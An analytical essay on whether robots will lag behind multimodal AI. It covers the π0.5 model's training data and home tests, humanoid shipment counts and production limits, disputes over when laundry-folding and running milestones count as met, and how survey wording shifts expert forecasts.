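A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model that produces movements as well as text. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built one called π0.5 for a robot with wheels and two arms, each with a simple two-fingered gripper. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in the paper *π0.5*. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink.

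1. Four cameras photograph the scene. One faces forwards, one faces backwards and there is one on each wrist. Sensors also measure the positions of the robot's joints.
2. Software cuts the pictures into small patches. It converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the joint positions into lists of numbers that a single network can process together.
3. The model produces a short text that describes the next step, such as "pick up the plate".
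4. A smaller part of the network uses this text and the latest pictures to produce a short sequence of movements. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them ten times, until they resemble the movements in its training data.
5. Each movement is a set of 18 or 19 numbers, which are targets for the arms, grippers, body and wheels. The robot receives 50 sets a second, and simple controllers drive the motors towards them. No separate software plans a path or checks for collisions.

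The cycle then repeats with new pictures. In probability notation, where the bar means "given", the model combines two predictions:

P(step, movement | pictures, instruction) = P(step | pictures, instruction) × P(movement | pictures, step)

Developers train such a model mainly by imitation. They give it recordings of robots doing tasks and adjust it so that it is more likely to produce the recorded movements.

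### What a robot can learn from the web

The team had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. That is ten weeks of full-time work for one person. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot, laboratory tasks, and web pictures with captions or questions.

The formula shows why this might work. To choose the next step, the model has to know which object is a drying rack and that dirty plates belong in the sink, which it can learn from pictures and text. To choose the movement, it has to know how to close a gripper on a plate, which it can learn from any robot that has picked up plates, even an arm fixed to a table. An unfamiliar kitchen then mostly contains things the model already knows, in a new arrangement.

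Black and colleagues tested this by retraining the model without some of the data.

| Data left out | Effect on housework in mock homes | Effect on picking up unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and text | No statistically significant change | Significantly worse |
| Fixed robot arms in many homes | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Various robots in laboratories | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |

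Web data thus helped the robot find the right object, and the team reports that it also helped the robot choose the next step. It made no clear difference to the housework as a whole, whereas data from other robots did. Each version had ten trials on each of four tasks, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from web data. If this holds generally, better multimodal models won't end the lag by themselves, because someone will still have to collect a lot of data from robots.

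In a more encouraging experiment, the team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, and performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of places. The version trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. With 104 places, then, being in an unfamiliar room made almost no difference on these tasks, and most of the remaining failures must have had causes that would also affect a robot in a familiar room.

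### Tests in homes and in workplaces

The team then took π0.5 to three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. Each task took about two to five minutes. Black and colleagues found that the robot succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. They believe π0.5 was the first system of its kind to do long, dexterous jobs, such as cleaning a kitchen, in entirely new homes.

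The scores measure how much of a task the robot completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would get about 50%. Each score is an average of only ten trials. A robot that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row, so even ten perfect trials would not show that a householder could rely on the robot. It would take about 150 successes in a row to show, with the same confidence, that a robot succeeds at least 98% of the time.

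Other teams have built on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes two of its successors and tests such models on more varied tasks that require moving around, spatial reasoning and long sequences of actions. It aims to judge more realistically whether they are ready for use.

Robots have done far more work in factories and warehouses. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) gives data on two humanoids, Digit from the American company Agility Robotics and Figure 02 from its competitor Figure AI.

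| Robot | Job | Place | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Three tidying tasks | Three unfamiliar homes | 10 trials per task in each home |
| Digit | Moving storage boxes | GXO warehouse in Georgia | Over 100,000 boxes |
| Digit | Moving storage boxes | Schaeffler sites | About 25,000 boxes, with roughly 98% accuracy |
| Figure 02 | Loading sheet-metal parts | BMW factory in South Carolina | Over 90,000 parts in 11 months |

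The tests in homes were varied but included few trials, while the robots in each workplace repeated one job many times in one controlled area. Neither shows how often a robot would succeed at many different jobs in places it had never seen. The workplace volumes are also modest. If BMW's factory ran five days a week, 90,000 parts is about 390 a day, shared between several robots.

### The case that robots will stay behind

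Robots could still lag despite these results, because they lack the ready supply of training data that language models had. Developers could train language models on billions of pages that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record how a hand moves when it unloads a dishwasher. GESDA's *Robotics and embodied intelligence* concludes that robots will need vast amounts of real-world data, which is difficult and expensive to collect, though better simulators could help.

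Videos of people doing housework can't fully replace that data, since a video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. π0.5 takes in pictures, text and the robot's own position, but no touch data. A person holding a wet glass can feel it start to slip and tighten her grip at once, but a robot that relies on cameras can't react until the glass has visibly moved.

Companies are also finding robot hands hard to perfect, according to Cone and McLoughlin's *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (2025). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £57 million programme on robot dexterity, according to techUK's *From apps to actuators*, so at least one public funder thinks the problem needs years of research. Software can make up for some of this, as Physical Intelligence has managed high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

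Errors also cost more in the physical world. A chatbot's user can ask again, but nobody can undo a broken plate or a burn. Digit's 98% accuracy implies that something went wrong with about 500 of the 25,000 boxes, which a warehouse can cope with if staff are nearby. Suppose a home robot handled each dish with the same reliability and had 30 dishes to clear. Its chance of getting through them all without a mistake would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To have a 99% chance, it would need to succeed with 99.97% of individual dishes, which means about sixty times fewer errors. (This is a little harsh, because a robot that misses a plate can often just try again.)

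Robots in homes also have to handle a huge variety of objects they have never seen and complete long sequences of steps, as *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out. To become common, they need models small enough to run on low-power computers on board, but the best multimodal models run in data centres.

The sceptics' best argument is the one about data, but it may also be the first to weaken. Many of the humanoids sold in 2026 went to laboratories and to government centres that collect training data. If 1,000 robots each recorded four hours a day for 250 days, they would produce a million hours, or 2,500 times what Black and colleagues had from mobile robots in homes. The value of that data would depend heavily on where the robots recorded it, because a thousand robots folding the same shirts in one hall would provide little of the variety that helped π0.5.

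### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Even the total number of humanoids is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of the year, and Sellers adds a fourth from the research firm IDC.

| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
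| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese companies only | Over 30,000 |

Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which took its total for the year past 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

IDC estimates that about 70% of first-half humanoid shipments went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. About 30% went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025.

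| Period | Shipped | Share sent to real-world work | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18,500 | 16% | 3,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 25,000 | 30% | 7,500 |
| July to September 2026 | 16,000 | 30% (assumed) | 4,800 |

The total is about 15,000, or a little over 18,000 if half of the third-quarter robots went to work. The true figure could also be lower, since customers retire some machines, as BMW's supplier did with its Figure 02s. Factories have over five million industrial robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), so there are more than 300 for every working humanoid.

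Some of the work humanoids do is also undemanding. Eastmoney reports that most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Greeting visitors is a real use that customers pay for, but it requires much less dexterity than clearing a table. The factory and warehouse jobs are mostly moving boxes or loading parts. Trials are also expensive, with Agility charging employers about $500,000 to test Digit on their own sites.

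The Government Office for Science wrote in its 2026 scenarios that companies were broadly deploying humanoids such as Tesla's Optimus. This was wrong about Optimus, which Tesla started building on a production line only in the last quarter of 2026, months after the scenarios came out. Tesla expects to start selling it to other companies around the end of 2027. For humanoids in general, "broadly" is defensible only if it means in many kinds of places rather than in large numbers. The claim also fits poorly with the Office's own middle scenarios, in which AI-guided robots are still not widespread outside industry in 2030. The Office had been more careful in a separate assessment of humanoids in March 2025, where it stressed the uncertainty about when they would improve and whether they would be worth their cost.

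Companies that make humanoids are naturally more optimistic. Executives at Agibot, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said 2026 would be the year the industry moved from testing to large-scale commercial use, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The share of robots put to work nearly doubled, but 70% still go to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so the industry has not yet reached large-scale commercial use.

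### How fast production could grow

Even if a model could do every household chore tomorrow, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated for Epoch AI how long this would take, starting from production in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
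| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure, because growth is easy from a tiny base and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. But growth in 2026 has stayed close to the trend. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

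The main physical bottleneck is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four of another type, called cycloidal. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000

So if every reducer went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year. More dexterous hands would lower this limit. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

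These figures make one of Tesla's targets look very ambitious. Elon Musk told investors in October that the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Epoch AI calculated that the current supply of reducers limits production worldwide to half that number.

Building a new factory also takes time, at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, although converting a car factory can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

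Denain and Rivière also looked at what happened when demand for complicated products suddenly jumped. In the Second World War, for example, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. They then imagined that robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be practically unlimited, and asked how many humanoids the world could make per year by the end of 2030.

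| Annual rate at the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output grows aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Billions of people do physical work, so even the middle range would leave most of it to humans in 2030. Rivière made a similar point in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which collects forecasts about manual jobs, when he observed that eliminating 7 million of them would take a lot of robots. If each job required one robot and the world made 3 million robots a year, that would take more than two years of global output.

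These estimates could be too low. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help to build more robots. AI that already does a growing share of AI research might also speed up factory design, though it can't shorten the time concrete takes to set. The estimates also focus on humanoids, but manufacturers already make drones and wheeled robots by the million, so a much better model could spread sooner in those robots for work that doesn't require two arms. HumanoidMegaHub, a trade index, reported in December 2026 that Amazon was already running a large robot model on 500 robots.

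### What forecasters expect now

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). In July 2026, with 112 people forecasting, the chance was 74%.

The price is probably the easier condition to meet. The average humanoid sold in the first half of 2026 cost about $29,600, but the forecasters noted that many robots already cost less than $20,000. Learning from video is harder, and the forecasters cited the continuing need for human remote control as a reason for doubt. They also cited uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason to expect a yes, so some of the 74% may reflect a hope that the judges will be lenient.

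The rise doesn't show that the forecasters were too cautious in October, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters' 45% forecasts can climb to 74% in up to 61% of cases (0.45 / 0.74). Such moves should be quite common when a field is changing quickly.

In an October 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), a smaller group of 23 forecasters made a much bolder forecast of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. IDC expects annual shipments of all humanoids to pass 750,000 by 2030. If shipments grew steadily from 54,000 in 2026 to that level, they would total only about 1.5 million over the five years, including robots for factories, shops and laboratories. Either IDC's forecast is much too low or the 23 forecasters' is much too high, and the second seems more likely given how little humanoids can do in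 a home.

One recent wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also covered robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' 2050 median covers only desk work, so it can't be applied to robots. Their forecast for driverless taxis is more relevant, although driving doesn't involve picking up objects.

In Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market* (2026), industry experts' estimates of how long humanoids will take to reach market scale range from two years to a decade. The optimists include Wang Xiaogang, who chairs a Chinese robotics company and expects a tipping point by 2027. The consultancy Gartner, which doesn't sell robots, is far more cautious and predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 will use them in production in manufacturing or supply chains.

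Sceptics have also made mistakes. The annual *State of AI* report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. It rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that investors didn't wait for the robots to prove useful, and adds that its doubts about deployment may still prove right. By September 2026 some investors had become more demanding. Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock-market listing and Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of other listings, according to Euronews.

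### What to watch until the end of 2028

The two sides predict different things for the next two years, so we can begin to test their views before 2035. The thresholds below are rough, but specific enough to show whether a prediction was wrong.

| Observation | Would suggest the lag is ending | Would suggest it is continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in unfamiliar homes | Outside testers see robots finish several whole chores in over 95% of hundreds of trials | Developers still publish a few trials with partial credit |
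| Remote help | One person can supervise dozens of home robots | Most home robots need an operator for difficult tasks |
| New humanoids sent to real-world work | More than half, many of them handling varied objects | About 30%, or growth mainly in greeting and entertaining |
| Companies using humanoids in production | Well over Gartner's limit of 20 | Fewer than 20 |
| Optimus | Outside customers buy it and then order more | Sales to other companies slip beyond 2028 |
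| Reducers | Output more than doubles because robot makers place large orders | Suppliers delay expansion for lack of orders |

Repeat orders are particularly informative because a company can buy its first robot out of curiosity or for publicity, but will probably buy fifty more only if the first was useful. State of AI suggests tracking contract renewals, the hours robots work, how often people have to intervene, and the cost of maintenance and installation. Total shipments are much less informative, since they could keep doubling for another two years on sales to laboratories and theme parks.

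The tests in homes matter most for settling the disagreement about multimodal models. If success rates keep rising as developers add more homes and robots to the training data, then money can fix the shortage of data, and investors have shown that they will spend it. If the robots recognise everything in a kitchen but still drop things, the sceptics were right that touch and hands were the problem. Early success in factories would be weaker evidence, because a factory can rearrange the work to suit the robot.

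## When a capability counts as having arrived

People can agree about what robots did in 2026 and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. For example, a laundry-folding robot went on sale in California that February, but it is slow, and a remote worker takes over when it gets stuck. The researchers who estimated in 2016 when robots would fold laundry may or may not have had such a machine in mind.

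### Four thresholds

At least four different events could count as the arrival of a capability:

- **Shown once:** a machine does the task at least once, after as much preparation as its makers like.
- **Reliable in new settings:** it succeeds nearly every time, with objects and in places that its makers didn't choose.
- **Sold at a workable price:** customers can buy it, and it is worth what it costs them.
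- **Widely used:** it does a noticeable share of the work.

The 2016 survey set a lower bar than any of these, since a task could count as feasible before any machine had done it.

A system can demonstrate a capability years before it performs reliably. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the challenges they attempted. Holson's forecast looks far too cautious if one success is enough, but it could still be about right if the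 robot has to be reliable enough for people to trust it.

Some forecasts were wrong whichever threshold is used. In 2019, researchers gave a 50% chance that a robot would be able to assemble an IKEA chair faster than a typical person by about spring 2025. The closest example Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 was a robot that held shelf planks in place while a person put in the screws.

### Folding laundry

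The 2016 milestone was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, and the median forecast for reaching it was late 2021. By 2026 several companies had robots that could fold laundry, but their results varied widely depending on the items.

| Robot | What it folded | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth of a person's on simple items |
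| Physical Intelligence | Harder items such as jeans | 75% | A tenth of a person's or less on jeans |
| DYNA-1, from DYNA Robotics | Over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of a person's |

Speed is the main reason to say that no robot has met the milestone as worded. Even the 60% figure may overstate DYNA-1's speed relative to a person's. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. An improved version folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, which is probably too slow for a shop employee.

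Without the speed requirement, robots had folded laundry by 2025, about four years after the forecast date. They have also become reliable at folding towels. DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The French company Gobano Robotics announced a 99.5% success rate over 18 hours without human help in an industrial laundry (Nikitas, 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*).

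A basket of mixed clothes is harder. Rivière and Denain report that a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but they class laundry as "validated in lab", two steps below commercial production on their five-step scale. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson warns against reading too much into folding videos, because basic laundry suits current techniques unusually well.

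Home laundry robots went on sale before they could work reliably without human help. Weave Robotics began shipping Isaac 0 in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026 for about $8,000. The robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, and remote staff correct its mistakes (Jungco, *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, 2026). It can't handle bed sheets, large blankets or anything inside out (Geekspin, *This $8,000 laundry folding robot still needs a human helper*, 2026). So a capability can reach the market early if people correct the machine's mistakes, as they do for driverless taxis.

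Whether the price is workable depends on the household. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* lists the next model, Isaac 1, at $7,999 or $449 a month, while other home robots start at around $19,000. The subscription comes to about $104 a week, though Isaac 1 also moves around the home and tidies up.

Few people use these robots so far. New Atlas repeats the company's claim that Isaac 0 handles more than 1,000 pounds of laundry a week. If a household washes 20 pounds a week, that is the laundry of about 50 households.

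### The 5 km race

The other milestone was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. Nobody has staged exactly that race, but Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoids each April since 2025.

Tiangong Ultra won the first race in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Fortune reports that it fell once and followed a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his back. Fortune also says that it used three batteries, whereas TechNode (2025) counts three battery swaps, which would mean four batteries. Teams could replace their robot during the race, according to the Global Times. Smithsonian Magazine counted six finishers among the 21 robots.

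A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The men's world record was 57:20 (Jones, 2026, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*). A remote-controlled robot finished in 48:19, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). That made its official time about 57:59, slower than both the winner's time and the human record.

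The distance is the easiest objection to answer. A half-marathon is 21.0975 km, so the winner averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, while the best human runners take about twelve and a half minutes to run 5 km. At the World Humanoid Robot Games that August, a robot ran 1,500 metres in 2:21.64, compared with a human record of 3:26, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Since robots have been faster than people at both 1.5 km and 21 km, they are probably faster at 5 km too.

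Battery changes matter little at 5 km too. Even if Tiangong Ultra used four batteries in 2025, each lasted more than 5 km on average. (A faster robot may drain them sooner.)

Human help is a more serious objection. The 2026 winner steered itself, but it crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). It ran on a mapped and rehearsed course, with a support crew following and barriers between the robots and the human runners. Only 38% of the robots ran without a remote pilot.

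Rodney Brooks called the race a publicity stunt, because the robots had shown no ability to run safely among people or on an unknown route. Alan Fern, who helped build the two-legged robot Cassie, accepted that the robots were autonomous for that task, much like an early self-driving car that could only stay in its lane. He would have been more impressed by a robot that found its way through a crowded market it had never seen. His collaborator Jonathan Hurst compared such complaints to objecting that the first cars couldn't fly.

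All three could be right, because the 2016 wording only required a robot to win. It left out maps, crowds, falls and remote control. If the milestone had only required a two-legged robot to complete 5 km outdoors, Cassie would have met it in 2021.

### The same forecast under four thresholds

The average of the 2016 forecasts for the race was spring 2028. That was too early or too late depending on the threshold, but the laundry forecast was too early under all four.

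| Threshold | Laundry, forecast for late 2021 | 5 km race, forecast for spring 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once | About four years too early if a slow robot counts; otherwise still unmet | About two years too late |
| Reliable in new settings | Too early; met only for simple items such as towels | Unmet, but could still arrive on time |
| Sold at a workable price | At least four years too early, even if remote help counts | Probably too early, since nobody sells a robot for this |
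| Widely used | Too early | Almost certainly too early |

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on how the answers are averaged. The median of the researchers' raw answers for the race was mid-2026, which was right to within a few months.

These verdicts affect the survey's score by different amounts. The 2016 researchers were 90% sure that a robot would fold laundry by mid-2026, so the verdict on laundry changes the Brier score by 0.025. The raw forecast for the race had reached exactly 50%, which scores the same whichever way the race is judged.

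People can cite laundry as evidence that experts expect robots too early, or the race as evidence that they expect them too late. Laundry is the better guide to useful robots, because Honor's robot had powerful hips, light feet and very small arms, which help a robot run but not do housework.

### Seeing correctly once and every time

Multimodal models can also seem to have or lack a capability depending on the threshold. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants with different names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

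The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance of drawing only correct answers when picking four of the six answers to every question in a family, or 16 answers in all. If a model got c of the six right, its chance on that question is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A model that gets one of its 24 answers wrong scores 5/15 on that question and 1 on each of the other three, so its score for the family falls from 100% to 33%.

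| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the strict score. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 tries at a question right only 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

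A model that fails the strict test may still match or beat people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the best models scored higher on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people were consistent, but someone with that accuracy and random errors would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time.

The choice of questions also favours people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once and at least three of four people got it right. So the results show where models still fail, but not how often they fail on easy questions in general.

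About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Since 58% of the questions had pictures, a question with a picture was at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. Extra reasoning barely helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by only 3 points on vision, compared with 42 on mathematics and algorithms.

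A different test can make the same ability look much further away. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. In July the best model tested, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, so the results of the two tests can't be compared directly. But a 2016 forecast that AI would see as well as people by 2026 would be right by the single-try score on the first test and badly wrong by the score on this one.

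### Years, probabilities, tasks and jobs

Rewording what is apparently the same question can also change the forecasts. AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 40. When it asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, according to the survey organisers' notes that Levermore quotes.

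In the 2016 survey, people who named years gave forecasts about 29% sooner than people who named probabilities, after Grace and colleagues controlled for respondents' region, seniority and citations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% to 49%. The team knew of no clear evidence on which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so it averaged the results from both.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a far larger effect.

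| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 9 years | 45 years |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 122 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Respondents should therefore have forecast that machines would be able to do every occupation no later than every task, but they forecast it 77 years later. That gap is larger than the 44 years between the forecasts of respondents who had studied in Asia and of those who had studied in North America.

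Respondents may have had different thresholds in mind for the two wordings. "Every task" may have suggested a list of things a machine can be shown to do, while "every occupation" may have led them to think about employers, customers and how long people would stay in their jobs. The definition excluded those considerations because it covered only whether machines could be built for each job, but many people probably didn't read it so strictly. The claim that researchers in 2016 expected human-level AI in 45 years relies on the wording about tasks.

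### Votes that became probabilities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had another wording problem in 2025. Its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but they had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

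A blogger who writes as titotal explained why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. (These numbers are close to titotal's.) The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best forecast of the vote is the average:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, her probability p of rapid progress would satisfy 85p + 20(1 − p) = 23, which gives about 5%. Her expected vote share equals her probability only if she expects everyone to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise.

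Many panellists probably answered the simpler question anyway. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. So we can't tell how much of the 23% reflects beliefs about AI rather than beliefs about the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, another forum writer, had spotted the mistake first. After Bouchard and titotal raised it, the institute corrected three passages to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. It also said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal largely accepted this, but still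 wanted the institute to ask for the probability directly and add separate, scorable questions about the vote.

Bouchard also objected to how the slow scenario treated robots. It had robots loading and unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, whereas Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Presenting such robots as slow progress might push panellists towards earlier dates. However, the comparison mixes two thresholds. The slow scenario's robots need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance, so they don't have to be reliable or general. Figure's humanoid had loaded and unloaded a dishwasher by February 2026, though the company hadn't shown it doing so in an unfamiliar kitchen.

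### Writing criteria for a robot milestone

These disputes suggest what the resolution criteria for a robot milestone need to specify. The last column applies them to laundry, with illustrative numbers.

| Condition | Why it matters | Possible rule for laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Robots fold towels much better than jeans | 200 items from ten households, including jeans, sheets and inside-out shirts |
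| Place | The robots in Beijing had rehearsed the course | Homes that the developer has never visited |
| Human help | Remote staff correct Isaac 0, and handlers picked up the race winner | No remote control and no rescues |
| Speed | Most folding robots are several times slower than people | At least as fast as the median of 20 shop employees with the same items |
| Success rate | Robots passed Holson's challenges while failing about half the time | At least 196 of the 200 items folded acceptably |
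| Judge | Companies usually report their own success rates | An outside tester, with unedited video |
| Price, if the forecast is about sales | Isaac 0's price includes remote workers | On sale to the public for under $10,000, including all support |

The number of trials matters as much as the success rate. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would have about a 3% chance of folding at least 196 of the 200 items, so a robot that passed would very likely have a true rate above 95%. With ten items, the 95% robot would have a 60% chance of a perfect score. A tester could also record how long the robot works before someone has to step in and whether it notices its own mistakes, as interest.co.nz suggests.

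Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing. According to Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a good milestone should also indicate real economic or social impact and rule out solutions that meet its wording but not its purpose. The survey's 5 km race for two-legged robots does poorly on both counts. The organisers chose it because they wanted tasks close to existing projects, which would be easier to think about (Grace 2016).

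Long criteria also have drawbacks, as the panel's three-and-a-half-page question showed. Describing the task once and then asking for a separate date for each threshold would probably work better. A panellist might answer 2027 for a demonstration, 2031 for reliable work in strangers' homes and 2040 for robots in a tenth of households. Anyone checking her answers later would know which event each date referred to.
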